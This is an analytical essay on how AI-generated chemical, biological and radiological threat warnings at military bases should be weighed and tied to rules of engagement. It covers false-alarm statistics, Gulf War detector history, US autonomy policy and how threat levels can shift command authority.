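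The published account doesn't name CSC2 or include accuracy figures, and systems can exchange data without a fault even when the data are wrong. Good indoor results may also not carry over to the field. At a trial of other prototypes in West Virginia in March 2026, a Marine told Seaton (2026) that equipment that seemed intuitive on the table was quite difficult to use outside, for instance when she had to press its buttons in thick protective gloves.

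### What one alarm is worth

Attacks are rare, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has excellent test results. Three numbers are enough to show this, and all the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a base divides its time into monitoring periods and an attack occurs in 1 of every 1,000. The detector sounds in 95% of the periods with an attack and in 1% of the periods without one. Over 100,000 periods there are 100 attacks, and the detector sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 periods without an attack. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

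Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

The alarm raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to almost 9%, which is a large and useful change for the commander. However, it is easy to misread "95% detection" as a 95% chance that the alarm is real, which would overstate the chance here by a factor of ten.

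The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 in 1,000, known as the prior probability. If intelligence reports or a radar track of incoming shells had raised it to 1 in 20, the same alarm from the same detector would be about 83% likely to be real. Cueing therefore both points the camera and changes how far anyone should believe the result. Software that reports a probability needs a source for its prior, and a wrong prior can be as harmful as a bad detector.

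The 1% false alarm rate is also worse than it sounds. If each period lasts ten minutes, each detector on the base will give one or two false alarms a day.

### The alarms of the 1991 Gulf War

American troops' main automatic warning device in the Gulf War, the M8A1, sampled the air continuously and sounded when it sensed nerve agent. According to a 1997 Department of Defense paper on the alarm, its designers made it very sensitive to give unprotected troops as much warning as possible. This made it less selective, or less able to ignore everything else. The designers knew there would be more false alarms as a result, but the desert produced far more than many soldiers expected. Engine exhaust, oil smoke, sand, heat and low batteries could all set it off.

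The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Investigation Unit on Gulf War Illnesses* (1998) counts over 12,000 of the devices in the theatre and says the total number of false alarms is impossible to determine. It suggests there could have been tens of thousands, including alarms set off only by maintenance.

The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses* (1997) gives much higher figures, taken from a report by the analyst Jonathan Tucker. He wrote that there were nearly 14,000 devices and that each went off two or three times a day on average. At that rate, there would have been 28,000 to 42,000 alarms a day and more than a million over six weeks of war. But Tucker also wrote of "tens of thousands" of alerts in total, so his average probably fits only the busiest devices.

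A soldier could check an alarm with a hand-held kit called the M256, but a reading took 10 to 15 minutes, according to a document on GulfLINK (1997), the Pentagon's website about the war, so troops had to put on their masks before checking. The alarms were made sensitive to give extra warning. After repeated false alarms, however, some soldiers turned them off and some commanders told their units to ignore or disable them, so those units lost that warning altogether.

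Pentagon officials maintained that all the American alarms were false. But they accepted as credible the reports of Czech teams that detected sarin and mustard near the Saudi border in January 1991, although they never identified the source. The Senate investigators found no direct evidence that Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against the coalition.

In March 1991, after the fighting had stopped, American engineers released nerve agent into the air when they blew up Iraqi bunkers at Khamisiyah without knowing what was inside. DVIDS's *DoD Says 98,910 Exposed to Low Levels of Nerve Agent* (1997) reports the Defense Department's estimate of how many of its own troops the cloud may have reached. A commander who took an alarm downwind of Khamisiyah for an Iraqi attack would have been wrong, even though the alarm would have identified the substance correctly.

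### What a second sensor adds

In the invented example, adding a second detector with the same error rates makes alarms much more reliable if the two detectors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. The second detector also catches about 90 of the 95 real attacks that set off the first, but repeats only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. When both detectors sound, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 90%.

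If the second detector does not sound an alarm, the chance drops to about 0.5%. Something like this happened at Al Jaber air base in Kuwait. A German-made reconnaissance vehicle called a Fox, which carried a chemical analyser, gave an alarm in thick smoke from burning oil wells. Hand-held kits found nothing, and two men riding on top of the vehicle without masks felt no symptoms. The Senate investigators thought the Pentagon was too cautious when it called the presence of an agent only "unlikely".

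Detectors in the same place are rarely fully independent, because the same smoke can set them off. Suppose that half of the first detector's false alarms come from something that also sets off the second. Both detectors then go off in about 500 of the 999 false alarms, and two alarms together mean an attack only about 15% of the time. Software that treats the detectors as independent would still report a 90% chance of an attack.

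In August 1991, an American team went to a girls' school in Kuwait to examine a container of suspicious liquid. The team's commander later told Congress that two Fox vehicles, detection paper and hand-held monitors had all indicated mustard agent. Years later, the Pentagon's investigators concluded that the liquid was red fuming nitric acid, a chemical often found around missiles, and that there had been no mustard agent. The school had served as a missile testing and maintenance site. The commander still believed his instruments, but the Senate investigators found the Pentagon's explanation credible, which would mean that all three kinds of instrument were wrong.

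A slower, more thorough test can be more useful than another quick one. When a Fox reconnaissance vehicle alerted for the nerve agent cyclosarin in samples from a metal can north of Kuwait City, a fuller analysis found only CS tear gas. Three independent laboratories agreed with that finding, according to DVIDS.

### When to act on a probability

A 9% chance of an attack may be plenty for one decision and far too little for another. To see why, let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss from failing to act in a real attack. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. Acting then costs C only if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting costs L only if there is an attack, so its expected cost is p × L. Acting is the better choice when

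p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and so the rule is to act when

p > C / (C + L)

The costs in this table are invented too, in arbitrary units of harm.

| Response | C | L | Act above | One alarm (9%) | Two independent alarms (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put on masks | 1 | 100 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Stop flying and clear the flight line | 20 | 80 | 20% | No | Yes |
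| Strike a suspected launch site | 1,000 | 100 | 91% | No | No, by a little |

Nerve agent kills quickly and putting on a mask does little harm, so it makes sense to mask even if the alarm is probably false, as military drill already requires. A needless strike could kill innocent people and perhaps start a wider war, so the threshold for a strike is very high.

The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs. L should include only the harm that the action would prevent. Bombing a launcher may prevent further attacks but can't remove gas already released, so L includes only the harm from further attacks and may be small. C can rise with repeated false alarms. The first needless masking of the day interrupts work for a few minutes, but the tenth leaves people hot and exhausted, and they may ignore the next alarm.

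The relevant probability also depends on the response. The decision to wear masks depends on the probability that something dangerous is in the air, regardless of who put it there. For a strike, the commander needs the probability that the targets carried out an attack and will do so again. Suppose readings from two detectors make an attack 90% likely, and intelligence gives a 70% chance that any such attack came from the suspected site. The chance that the site is responsible is then 63%, which is far below the threshold in the table and doesn't account for whether another attack is coming.

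A commander whose p exceeds the threshold for a strike must still find a hostile act or hostile intent, or have some other legal authority to use force.

### What a single colour hides

Whoever sets the screen to turn red at 20% implicitly chooses a ratio of C to L. In the table above, that threshold suits clearing the flight line but is much too high for masks and much too low for a strike. All three decisions may still depend on the same red box. Red may also mean either that an attack is likely or that it is unlikely but would be catastrophic. Those situations can call for different orders, and red alone doesn't show which one applies.

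The category can also hide how close the decision was. The plume-classifying network calculates a probability for each type of plume it was trained to recognise, then labels the image with the most probable type. A plume that scores 41% for one type and 39% for another gets the same label as one that scores 99% for the first type. Similarly, green may mean that working detectors have found nothing or that the area has no working detectors.

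Colours mean different things in different places. US air bases use them to show how soon an attack may come. Malaysian teams use red for the scene of the release, amber for possible contamination and green for ground that is safe enough for command posts and medics. A visiting officer could easily think a green zone means that no attack is likely.

A forecast on a map tends to look more certain than it is, because the software has to draw the edge of the cloud somewhere. In June 1996, the CIA's models showed the cloud from the Khamisiyah demolition travelling north for perhaps 25 miles, and the Pentagon presumed that about 400 soldiers had been exposed. A year later, new modelling showed it travelling south for perhaps 300 miles, over nearly 100,000 soldiers. *Gulf War Illnesses* (GAO, 2004) concluded that the available evidence could not adequately support the Pentagon's conclusions about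 exposure, and recommended against further use of the plume-modelling data. The modellers had spent years on this single event, whereas CSC2 is supposed to give immediate help with whatever is known about the source in the first minutes.

A display could show the likelihood of an attack alongside the evidence, for example "attack 9% likely; one detector; smoke nearby; kit result in 12 minutes". This takes longer to read than a red warning box, but it would give an officer good reason to order masks at once and to wait for the kit result before doing anything that can't be undone.

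## Three views on how the rules should treat AI warnings

A display that shows the evidence behind a threat level does not determine who should act on it. The officer at the air base could order people to put on masks, the software could sound the siren automatically, or a rule written beforehand could specify which of them acts on what evidence. Each arrangement has supporters, but few of them were considering CBR warnings, and much of the case for each comes from military practice or the wider debate about AI in war.

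### Leave the rules as they are

The view that the existing rules of engagement are enough for handling an AI warning of a chemical attack is inferred from US practice. No US official appears to have stated it publicly, but the public part of the Standing Rules of Engagement contains nothing specific to AI, and Pentagon statements repeatedly refer to the commander's responsibility.

The argument for this view is strong, because the SROE already let commanders weigh everything they know at the time. That has long included radar tracks, detector alarms and informers' tips, all of which are sometimes wrong. A competent commander gives less weight to a source that keeps being wrong, and will do the same with software.

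A special rule for AI would also need a definition of AI. The software that recognises a gas in a camera image might meet the definition while the wind forecast, an ordinary calculation, might not, even though an error in either could send people into the cloud. General rules tend to last longer. The SROE predate cheap drones, and a crew can still apply them to a drone.

In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official takes the same position on targeting, saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a similar approach to purchasing, in which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and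 domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it in February and March 2026. Under this approach, the law and the chain of command set the limits on use, and suppliers don't add their own.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the latest update was in January 2023.

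The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told other countries in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorize or operate these weapons must also follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. An officer therefore still has to consult the rules of engagement to know when to fire.

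The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. It therefore does not cover an unarmed scout drone that tests the air for nerve agent. On an ordinary reading, it also does not cover a program that only displays a threat level.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon could cover software as well as drones and missiles, because software can also "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS says that in practice people still apply the definition to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. It wants the definition to include such software explicitly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating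 the definitions.

A program that recommends a shot and waits for an officer's approval would probably fall outside the CSIS definition, since the officer still intervenes. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include one that only recommends a shot.

The existing directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that find possible targets and cue them to an operator. If the Army puts hazard warnings from CSC2 on the network that aims interceptors, as engineers tried to do in June 2026, officers reading the directive could reasonably disagree about whether the warning software had become part of such a system.

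The directive's text may also have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version by the end of November, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version, though it may not be the one in force.

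Members of Congress have tried to influence the rewrite. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from decision-support software's targeting recommendations. A Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also refers to human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that it doesn't detail what that judgment would look like.

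Because so little policy covers decision support, the case for leaving the rules alone depends on someone testing the software properly and on the commander knowing enough to doubt it. Recent evidence on both is discouraging.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's nonbinding tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the tenets had hired three of the ten people it was allowed to hire. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are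 too few to show how common these gaps are, but a commander can't assume that someone has checked the software before it reaches the field.

Training has also weakened. Military Times reports that the Army recently made CBRN training optional, leaving commanders to decide whether their units need it. An officer who has never trained with a detector may have only instinct for judging whether a threat level is right.

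### Let some responses start automatically

The table of invented costs in the previous section gives perhaps the best argument for automatic responses. If putting on masks makes sense whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%, a careful officer will almost always order them on after an alarm, so asking for approval adds delay and hardly ever changes the decision. The M8A1 alarm of the Gulf War already sounded without anyone's permission. Software could automatically sound the alarm across a whole base, shut the ventilation and warn the next town.

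NDIA's *CBRNE Readiness in the Age of Edge Decision-Making* states this view most plainly. The National Defense Industrial Association, an American trade group, hosted these remarks in 2025. (The E stands for explosives, and the "edge" is the front line, far from headquarters.) The remarks call for AI that can act within preset limits before a person decides, in emergencies "where seconds matter". They also ask for records that explain each alert or action, and for software that understands legal and ethical rules "for engagement", a phrase that seems to extend to the use of force.

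The examples don't support the argument very well, and nerve agent would have been a better choice. One example is a cloud of germs. A mask helps if people put it on before breathing them in, but today's laser sensors can map a cloud long before anyone knows what is in it, so the automatic response would have to start before the cloud was identified. Another is the detonation of a radiological device. The blast is over before software can respond, although a quick warning could still keep people out of the dust.

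The remarks also present Operation Midnight Hammer, the US air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, as proof of what AI can do. They credit AI with much of the planning but cite no source, and they describe some of what the software did only as "likely". Even if the whole account is true, planning an air raid is very different from deciding within seconds whether a mist is sarin or pesticide.

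The U.S. Army's case is more about danger than speed. The Army defines an autonomous CBRN system as one that can independently detect, identify or mitigate a threat. Its example is SkyRaider, a drone with a chemical detector that can finish a programmed search even after it loses GPS and contact with its operator. In a scenario the Army published in December 2025, a missile with a chemical warhead lands near a platoon. The platoon leader sends the drone to map the contamination, looks at the results, and then may send a robot to clean the ground the platoon has to cross. Because the machines work alone only after a person has decided to use them, the scenario supports sending robots in place of soldiers much more than it supports letting software decide when to send them.

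Automatic action may come soonest in decontamination. Army Times' *Fighting dirty* (2024) reported that the Army had concepts for automated decontamination sites but no programme for them. By February 2026 the Army was asking companies to describe robots for its Autonomous Decontamination System, which is meant to let a squad do a platoon's worth of cleaning. A robot would wash a vehicle with water, map the contamination, put decontaminant on the affected patches, wash the vehicle again and check the result with existing detectors. Companies had to state whether their machine was fully autonomous, kept an operator in the loop or worked by remote control, so the Army seems to have left that choice open.

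Starting such a robot without approval can cause harm. One of the decontaminants on the Army's list, High Test Hypochlorite, is a strong bleach that can injure people and corrode equipment. Washing may also remove the traces that investigators need to determine who was responsible. A rule could address both problems by requiring someone to clear the area and take a sample first, but then the robot could not start until a person had acted.

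Colonel James Harwell wants autonomous systems at the centre of the Army's chemical units. *Modernizing the Chemical Corps with Autonomous Capabilities* (Mauroni, 2026) quotes and criticises his plan, which appears in the November-December 2026 issue of the Army journal *Military Review*. Harwell would move chemical units from their specialist command into the corps and divisions they support, and equip them with cheap drones and AI decision support. (The journal's editors replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, to follow an executive order.) He argues that drones can stay in contaminated areas for long periods and that large numbers of them would form a dense network of sensors. Commanders would then wait less between a detection and a decision.

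Mauroni finds the reorganisation sensible but hard to get past the bureaucracy because most chemical units are now in the Reserve and National Guard. He considers the reliance on autonomous systems much riskier. He thinks Harwell hasn't shown how serious the chemical and biological threat to US forces is. Harwell mentions an AI model that identified more than 2,000 new substances at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX, and Mauroni replies that this hardly indicates what troops would face in a large war. A list of toxic molecules doesn't show whether anyone can make them, load them into a shell and keep them stable.

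In the passage Mauroni quotes, Harwell pairs the software with "experts capable of making informed decisions", which suggests that he wants faster human decisions rather than automatic responses. His plan would also partly address the shortage of trained people by putting specialists closer to the commanders who need them.

Air defence offers a clearer precedent for automatic action. Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. US policy therefore already accepts automatic fire at an incoming missile. The exemption is much less suited to a drone over an orchard, because the drone may not be attacking anyone.

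US targeting doctrine may be moving further in this direction. The Bloomberg report describes an unpublished revision, approved in April 2026, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. It covers targeting in general, so it is weak evidence about how the services would handle a chemical alarm.

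Automatic responses also give an enemy something to exploit. If one reading can put a whole base into masks, an enemy can slow down every aircraft mechanic there by setting off a few smoke canisters upwind. Gallego has a worse worry, that a foreign power might cause a hastily fielded system to kill friendly troops or local civilians so that the host country expels the Americans. An officer can also be fooled, but might notice that there have been four alarms that morning and nobody is ill.

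### Write down what the software may trigger

A government could instead use its ROE to specify what an AI system may trigger and what a person must check first. In *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, Tobias Vestner (2021) gives the fullest account of how this could work. Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wrote about military AI in general, before much of it existed, so applying his ideas to CBR warnings is an extension of his work.

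In Vestner's account, ROE can confine a system to a geographical zone and a list of tasks, and can set time limits on what it may do. They can require it to flag anything unexpected, allow it more autonomy in one phase of an operation than in another, and specify how an operator must monitor it. They can also limit the operator's authority, so that an unforeseen case goes up the chain of command. Vestner points out that most published policies demand meaningful human control over lethal force without explaining what that means in practice, and suggests a code of conduct or a set of model rules to fill the gap.

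For the air base, an invented set of such rules might read:

- The software may sound the alarm and shut the ventilation inside the perimeter on a single detector reading.
- It may launch an unarmed scout drone, but not a decontamination robot.
- It must alert the duty officer when detectors disagree or stop reporting.
- Before anyone treats its threat level as a reason to fire, an officer must look at the readings behind it and at separate evidence about the suspected attacker.
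- These permissions lapse after 12 hours unless the commander renews them.

Rules like these would let the siren sound at once but delay launching the interceptor, which is roughly appropriate because a launch is harder to reverse than an alarm. They would also record who chose the thresholds. A commander who disagreed with the 12-hour limit, or with putting on masks after a single reading, could object before an attack.

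International bodies support parts of this approach, but mostly for weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target, area, duration and scale of use, with a person able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. These proposals are close to Vestner's, but the ICRC wants binding international law, while Vestner describes rules that a state writes for its own forces.

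Vestner also describes European positions from that period. A European Parliament report said that AI must not replace human decisions or responsibility, and that people must be able to stop any military AI system. It also recommended regular independent audits. British doctrine on unmanned aircraft called for human control over autonomous weapons, and an ethics committee advising the French armed forces rejected fully autonomous ones.

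Decision support has received less attention. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 report from the University of Southern Denmark by Anna Nadibaidze, Ingvild Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, tries to correct this. It treats the interaction between people and software as the central problem, because software that only advises can still shape a decision to use force. The same reasoning applies to a threat level generated by AI.

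Governments have agreed on broad principles that cover decision support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. More than 50 governments have endorsed a political declaration, launched by the United States in 2023, that commits them to train users to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Neither text is a binding treaty, and because neither settles who may act on a chemical alarm, a state could follow both and still choose any of the three arrangements.

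The strongest objection to written limits, at least for American forces, comes from the law of self-defence. Supplemental measures can't limit a commander's right to defend the unit. If a crew honestly believes that a drone is about to spray them with nerve agent, a rule that makes them wait for an officer to inspect the readings may not bind them. This objection doesn't apply to rules on the software, because software has no right of self-defence. A government could therefore restrict what the system triggers much more firmly than what the crew does after seeing its output.

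Written rules also have to fit the people who use them. Vestner notes that ROE usually don't go to all the lower ranks, who often carry a card with a simplified version. Five conditions about detectors and time limits would take up most of that card. He also expects AI may help staffs manage ROE, and warns that rules could then become more detailed and change more quickly than people can follow. In an alliance, each country might want its own thresholds for the same display.

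A rule tied to a threat level may also become the kind of checklist that the SROE warn against. Vestner reports an argument that tactical AI mostly makes decisions by rule, whereas decisions at higher levels often depend on values. The orchard drone case suggests that the division is less clear. Whether to fire is a tactical decision, but a threshold written months earlier can't include everything it depends on, such as what farmers do in that district, how the drone has behaved and how much risk to a nearby village the commander will accept.

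### Where the three views divide

The case for leaving the rules alone depends on commanders keeping their authority once the software is in use. Vestner doubts that they will, because staff may act on the software's recommendations so quickly that these work as orders. If he is right, commanders could lose much of their actual authority even if the rules and their formal powers stay the same.

Written limits are worth the delay they cause only if human review works. Human review also has to work for an officer to stop an automatic response that has started by mistake. Experiments on overreliance in other fields suggest roughly how often people catch a wrong answer. If they rarely do, the argument for ordering masks automatically gets stronger, because the officer's approval was adding little, but the argument for firing on the basis of a threat level gets weaker under all three arrangements.

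All three views can accept a weak detector reading as a reason to put on masks, but they differ on what more is needed before using force. Supporters of existing rules would leave that decision to the commander, while a written rule could require separate evidence about the attacker. Software that fired on its own would need some way to obtain and judge that evidence.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone has followed the rules. Suppose the software raises a false alarm, a crew shoots down a crop-spraying drone, and the wreckage kills a villager. Under the existing rules, the commander is responsible for the decision. With automatic fire, part of the blame may belong to whoever set the threshold or approved the system. Under written limits, an officer who completed every required check might claim to have done nothing wrong, and the villagers would have to complain to whoever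 wrote the rule, which may be secret.

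## How a threat level can move authority without a change of commander

A commander can keep the same post, staff and written powers while other people start making more of the decisions. US air defence already separates command from permission to shoot. Under the U.S. Army's 2022 manual on short-range air defence, only Army commanders can command Army air-defence troops. Permission to shoot starts with the joint force commander, who runs all the services' forces in an operation. It normally passes to an area air defence commander and can go down as far as the leader of a single missile team.

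A CBR threat level could shift authority over decisions while the commander stays the same, sometimes without anyone intending it. Authority can move down to a junior officer whose powers begin at a set level, up to a headquarters watching the same screen, or sideways to the people who decide what counts as "high". It can also move in practice, without any formal change, when staff treat the software's recommendations as orders.

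### Down to a junior officer

Suppose the colonel in charge of an air base signs a rule that the captain on duty may let missile crews engage unidentified drones near the base once the threat level reaches high. At 3:10 one morning, the level rises from medium to high. The captain now holds a power that belonged to the colonel a minute earlier. The colonel set the condition for this transfer but did not decide when it would happen, and may still be asleep.

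The US process for writing ROE leaves plenty of room for this kind of pre-delegation. The Department of Defense tells staffs war-gaming a plan to look for powers that a higher headquarters normally keeps but will have to delegate. Subordinate commanders can also use a long list of supplemental measures unless a higher authority withholds them. Part of that list covers air defence, but the released copy omits the details.

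Air defence commanders can already tie authority to a threat level. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper rather than authoritative doctrine, describes how an area air defence commander sets limits "based upon the threat level" within which other control centres can use the commander's authority. CBR software would also automate the decision that the level has changed.

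The colonel can cancel the delegation, a higher commander can withhold it, and the captain can decline to use it. The records are also good. Units number their ROE requests and approvals in series and catalogue them, and combatant commanders must tell the Secretary of Defense even about measures that didn't need the Secretary's approval. An investigator with clearance could find out from the classified messages who gave the captain the power, but would need the software's own log to find out why the level rose at ten past three.

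If the threat level hovers around the threshold, the captain could gain and lose the power several times an hour. A crew might start tracking a drone when the level is "high" and be ready to fire only after it has dropped to "medium". The rule would have to state whether the power ends when the level drops or continues until a person withdraws it.

### Up to a headquarters watching the same screen

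With CSC2's shared maps, a general 500 km away may see a red box as soon as the colonel does. The general may decide that a suspected chemical attack is too serious for a colonel and tell the base to wait. The chemical label alone can draw the general's attention. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair* (2019) advises that a launcher able to carry weapons of mass destruction would normally justify diverting aircraft from a less immediate threat, such as an anti-aircraft missile site.

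The ROE process allows superiors to take decisions back. The Secretary of Defense can withhold measures that combatant commanders normally control, and higher commanders can do the same to those below them. While their communications last, air-defence units work under either centralized control, where a higher headquarters must approve each engagement, or decentralized control, where it monitors them and steps in only by exception. If the screens and radios support both, a commander can switch between them with just an order. The U.S. Air Force warns that the area air defence commander may take control of a base's own weapons if they can hit targets that matter to the whole theatre.

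The general can see the red box but may not know that a farmer sprays the orchard beside the base every Tuesday. The harm from a delay depends on the decision. Waiting for approval to strike a suspected launch site may do little harm if the gas is already out, but waiting for approval to put on masks could kill people within minutes. In US forces, nobody above the unit can remove its right of self-defence, and soldiers put on masks by drill, so the general has the least control over the most urgent decisions. A colonel who knows the general is watching may still wait for an approval that the general never meant to require.

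Commanders must report formal restrictions on Secretary-approved rules, but a phone request for the base to wait briefly may be recorded only in someone's notebook.

### Sideways to whoever defines "high"

In the earlier invented example, one detector sounded once or twice a day, and each alarm meant a 9% chance of an attack. If the software labels anything above 5% "high", every one of those alarms gives the captain the colonel's authority. If "high" starts at 20%, an alarm from that detector alone never does. An engineer who lowers the threshold from 20% to 5% therefore gives the captain authority that would otherwise take a signed order to delegate.

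Choosing the data has a similar effect. An analyst who feeds in the local crop-spraying schedule will lower the threat level on days when farmers are flying drones. If the analyst leaves the schedule out, on those days the captain will get the authority to fire.

The Department of Defense makes the operations staff responsible for developing ROE during a crisis. Its published steps, which date from 2005, cover policy, law, host-nation agreements and allied rules, but not software settings. The person who sets the software's threshold could be a contractor who has never seen the ROE.

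Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, studied the use of AI in Danish military headquarters and interviewed seven Danish and US experts from the armed forces and industry. They warn that proprietary "black box" models and commercial cloud services raise serious concerns about transparency and data management. They rightly count continual software improvement as an advantage, but an update could change the meaning of a "high" threat level after a commander has approved a rule that depends on it. They recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard of a responsible commander.

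A commander who dislikes a changed threshold can refuse to attach any powers to it, but only if they know it has changed. The record of the change may be in a company's software version history, where an investigator reading ROE messages wouldn't look. The simplest remedy is probably to write the threshold into the ROE message, so that the delegation lapses if anyone changes the number without issuing a new message.

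### In practice, to the software

Vestner uses a definition from NATO and the US Army, in which an order conveys instructions from a superior to a subordinate. Software isn't a superior, so under this definition it can't give orders. But Vestner expects a software recommendation to work like an order when staff don't question it, have no time to assess it, or can't understand how the system reached it. He writes that the system then "de facto issues orders to humans". A soldier who receives an instruction on a tablet may not know whether a person or a program wrote it, and Vestner wants doctrine to require openness about this.

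In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish time pressure on staff that is inherent, as when a missile is minutes away, from time pressure that comes from the organisation. Their example of organisational pressure is Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, as unnamed sources described it to +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to these sources, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated, and reviewers often served as a "rubber stamp", giving each target about 20 seconds.

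These accounts are anonymous, and picking targets for bombing is a different job from watching for gas. Nerve agent leaves little time to decide, but a cluster of sick soldiers usually leaves hours. A headquarters could still create the kind of pressure reported in Gaza in a CBR cell if, for example, it scored duty officers on how quickly they acted on alerts.

Officers also have a personal reason to go along with the software. Amoroso and colleagues observe that an officer who wrongly overrides it will take the blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Even a conscientious officer faces a trade-off, which they describe for nuclear early warning: checking a fast warning can use up the time it gained.

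No part of the ROE process authorizes this shift. The Department of Defense reminds commanders that ROE "can never substitute for their sound judgment", and a threat level on a screen surely has a weaker claim to do so than an approved rule. On paper, the officer can reject any recommendation. But the record is misleading because it shows that a named person approved every action without distinguishing a 20-second approval from a careful one. A better log would show how long the officer had to decide, which readings they opened and how often officers in that post reject recommendations.

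### What air defence keeps apart

Air defence has long experience of warning people without changing what crews may shoot at. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, already used red, yellow and white warnings in 1958, and only its commander, the deputy or a designated representative could declare or end one. US forces still use the same colours. The current manual from the U.S. Army keeps them apart from two other controls:

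| Control | What it settles | Choices | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence warning | How likely an attack is | White: improbable. Yellow: probable. Red: imminent or under way | The area air defence commander sets a baseline; subordinates may raise it but not lower it |
| Weapons control status | What crews may fire at | Hold: only in self-defence or on a higher order. Tight: only targets identified as hostile. Free: anything not positively identified as friendly | The area air defence commander or a delegate, for a stated area and time |
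| Fire control order | What to do about one target, or all firing | Engage, cease fire or hold fire | The area air defence commander or a delegate |

A base can be at warning red and weapons tight, the normal weapons status. Crews then expect an attack at any moment but may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Raising the warning from yellow to red doesn't widen that permission. Someone must also change the weapons status, and it may not be the person who raised the warning.

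The separation has limits. The same commander may set both controls on much the same evidence, and the manual doesn't forbid changing them together. Crews also keep the right of self-defence at every weapons status. Still, a warning can't loosen the rules for firing without a second decision.

CBR warning could copy much of this. For protection, US air bases already match alarm colours to set levels of masks and suits. A drone or missile carrying an agent is also an air target, so the existing weapons control status covers it. The Army's local air warnings offer a model for linking alarms to responses. "Dynamite", for instance, means aircraft or missiles are attacking or inbound, and each unit's written procedures should explain how to respond.

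Other parts of the air defence model don't transfer to chemical threats. Air defence works on a track, the recorded path of one object. As the U.S. Air Force describes it, the system detects the track, identifies and labels it, judges the threat and assigns a weapon if one is needed, so the warning and the shot can concern the same object. A chemical detector reports a substance, and there may be no object to pass to a missile crew. Nothing like "weapons free" could apply to a gas cloud, because permission to shoot anyone nearby who wasn't known to be friendly would violate the rule of distinction. An air warning can return to white when the aircraft leave, but some agents stay on the ground long afterwards, so the all-clear also has to work differently.

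The SROE's section on satellites may be a closer model. It does not limit a commander's power to protect a satellite passively, for example by moving it or turning it off. Before using force in self-defence, though, commanders must carefully consider how much they know about what is happening in orbit. Similarly, a unit in a gas cloud can protect itself at once but may not know who is responsible.

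### A sample rule

The following rule is an illustration for one air base. No armed force is known to use it.

> When the threat level is high, the software sounds the alarm and everyone in the affected area masks. Anyone may sound the alarm or mask at a lower level. Only the duty officer named on the roster, or the named deputy, may order an evacuation, after checking the wind, the route and the detector readings. The threat level gives nobody added authority to use force. The weapons control status stays the same until the officer entitled to change it does so, and the right of self-defence is unaffected. Only the duty officer may end the alarm, after a test of the air. The base commander approves the threshold for "high" and signs every change to it.

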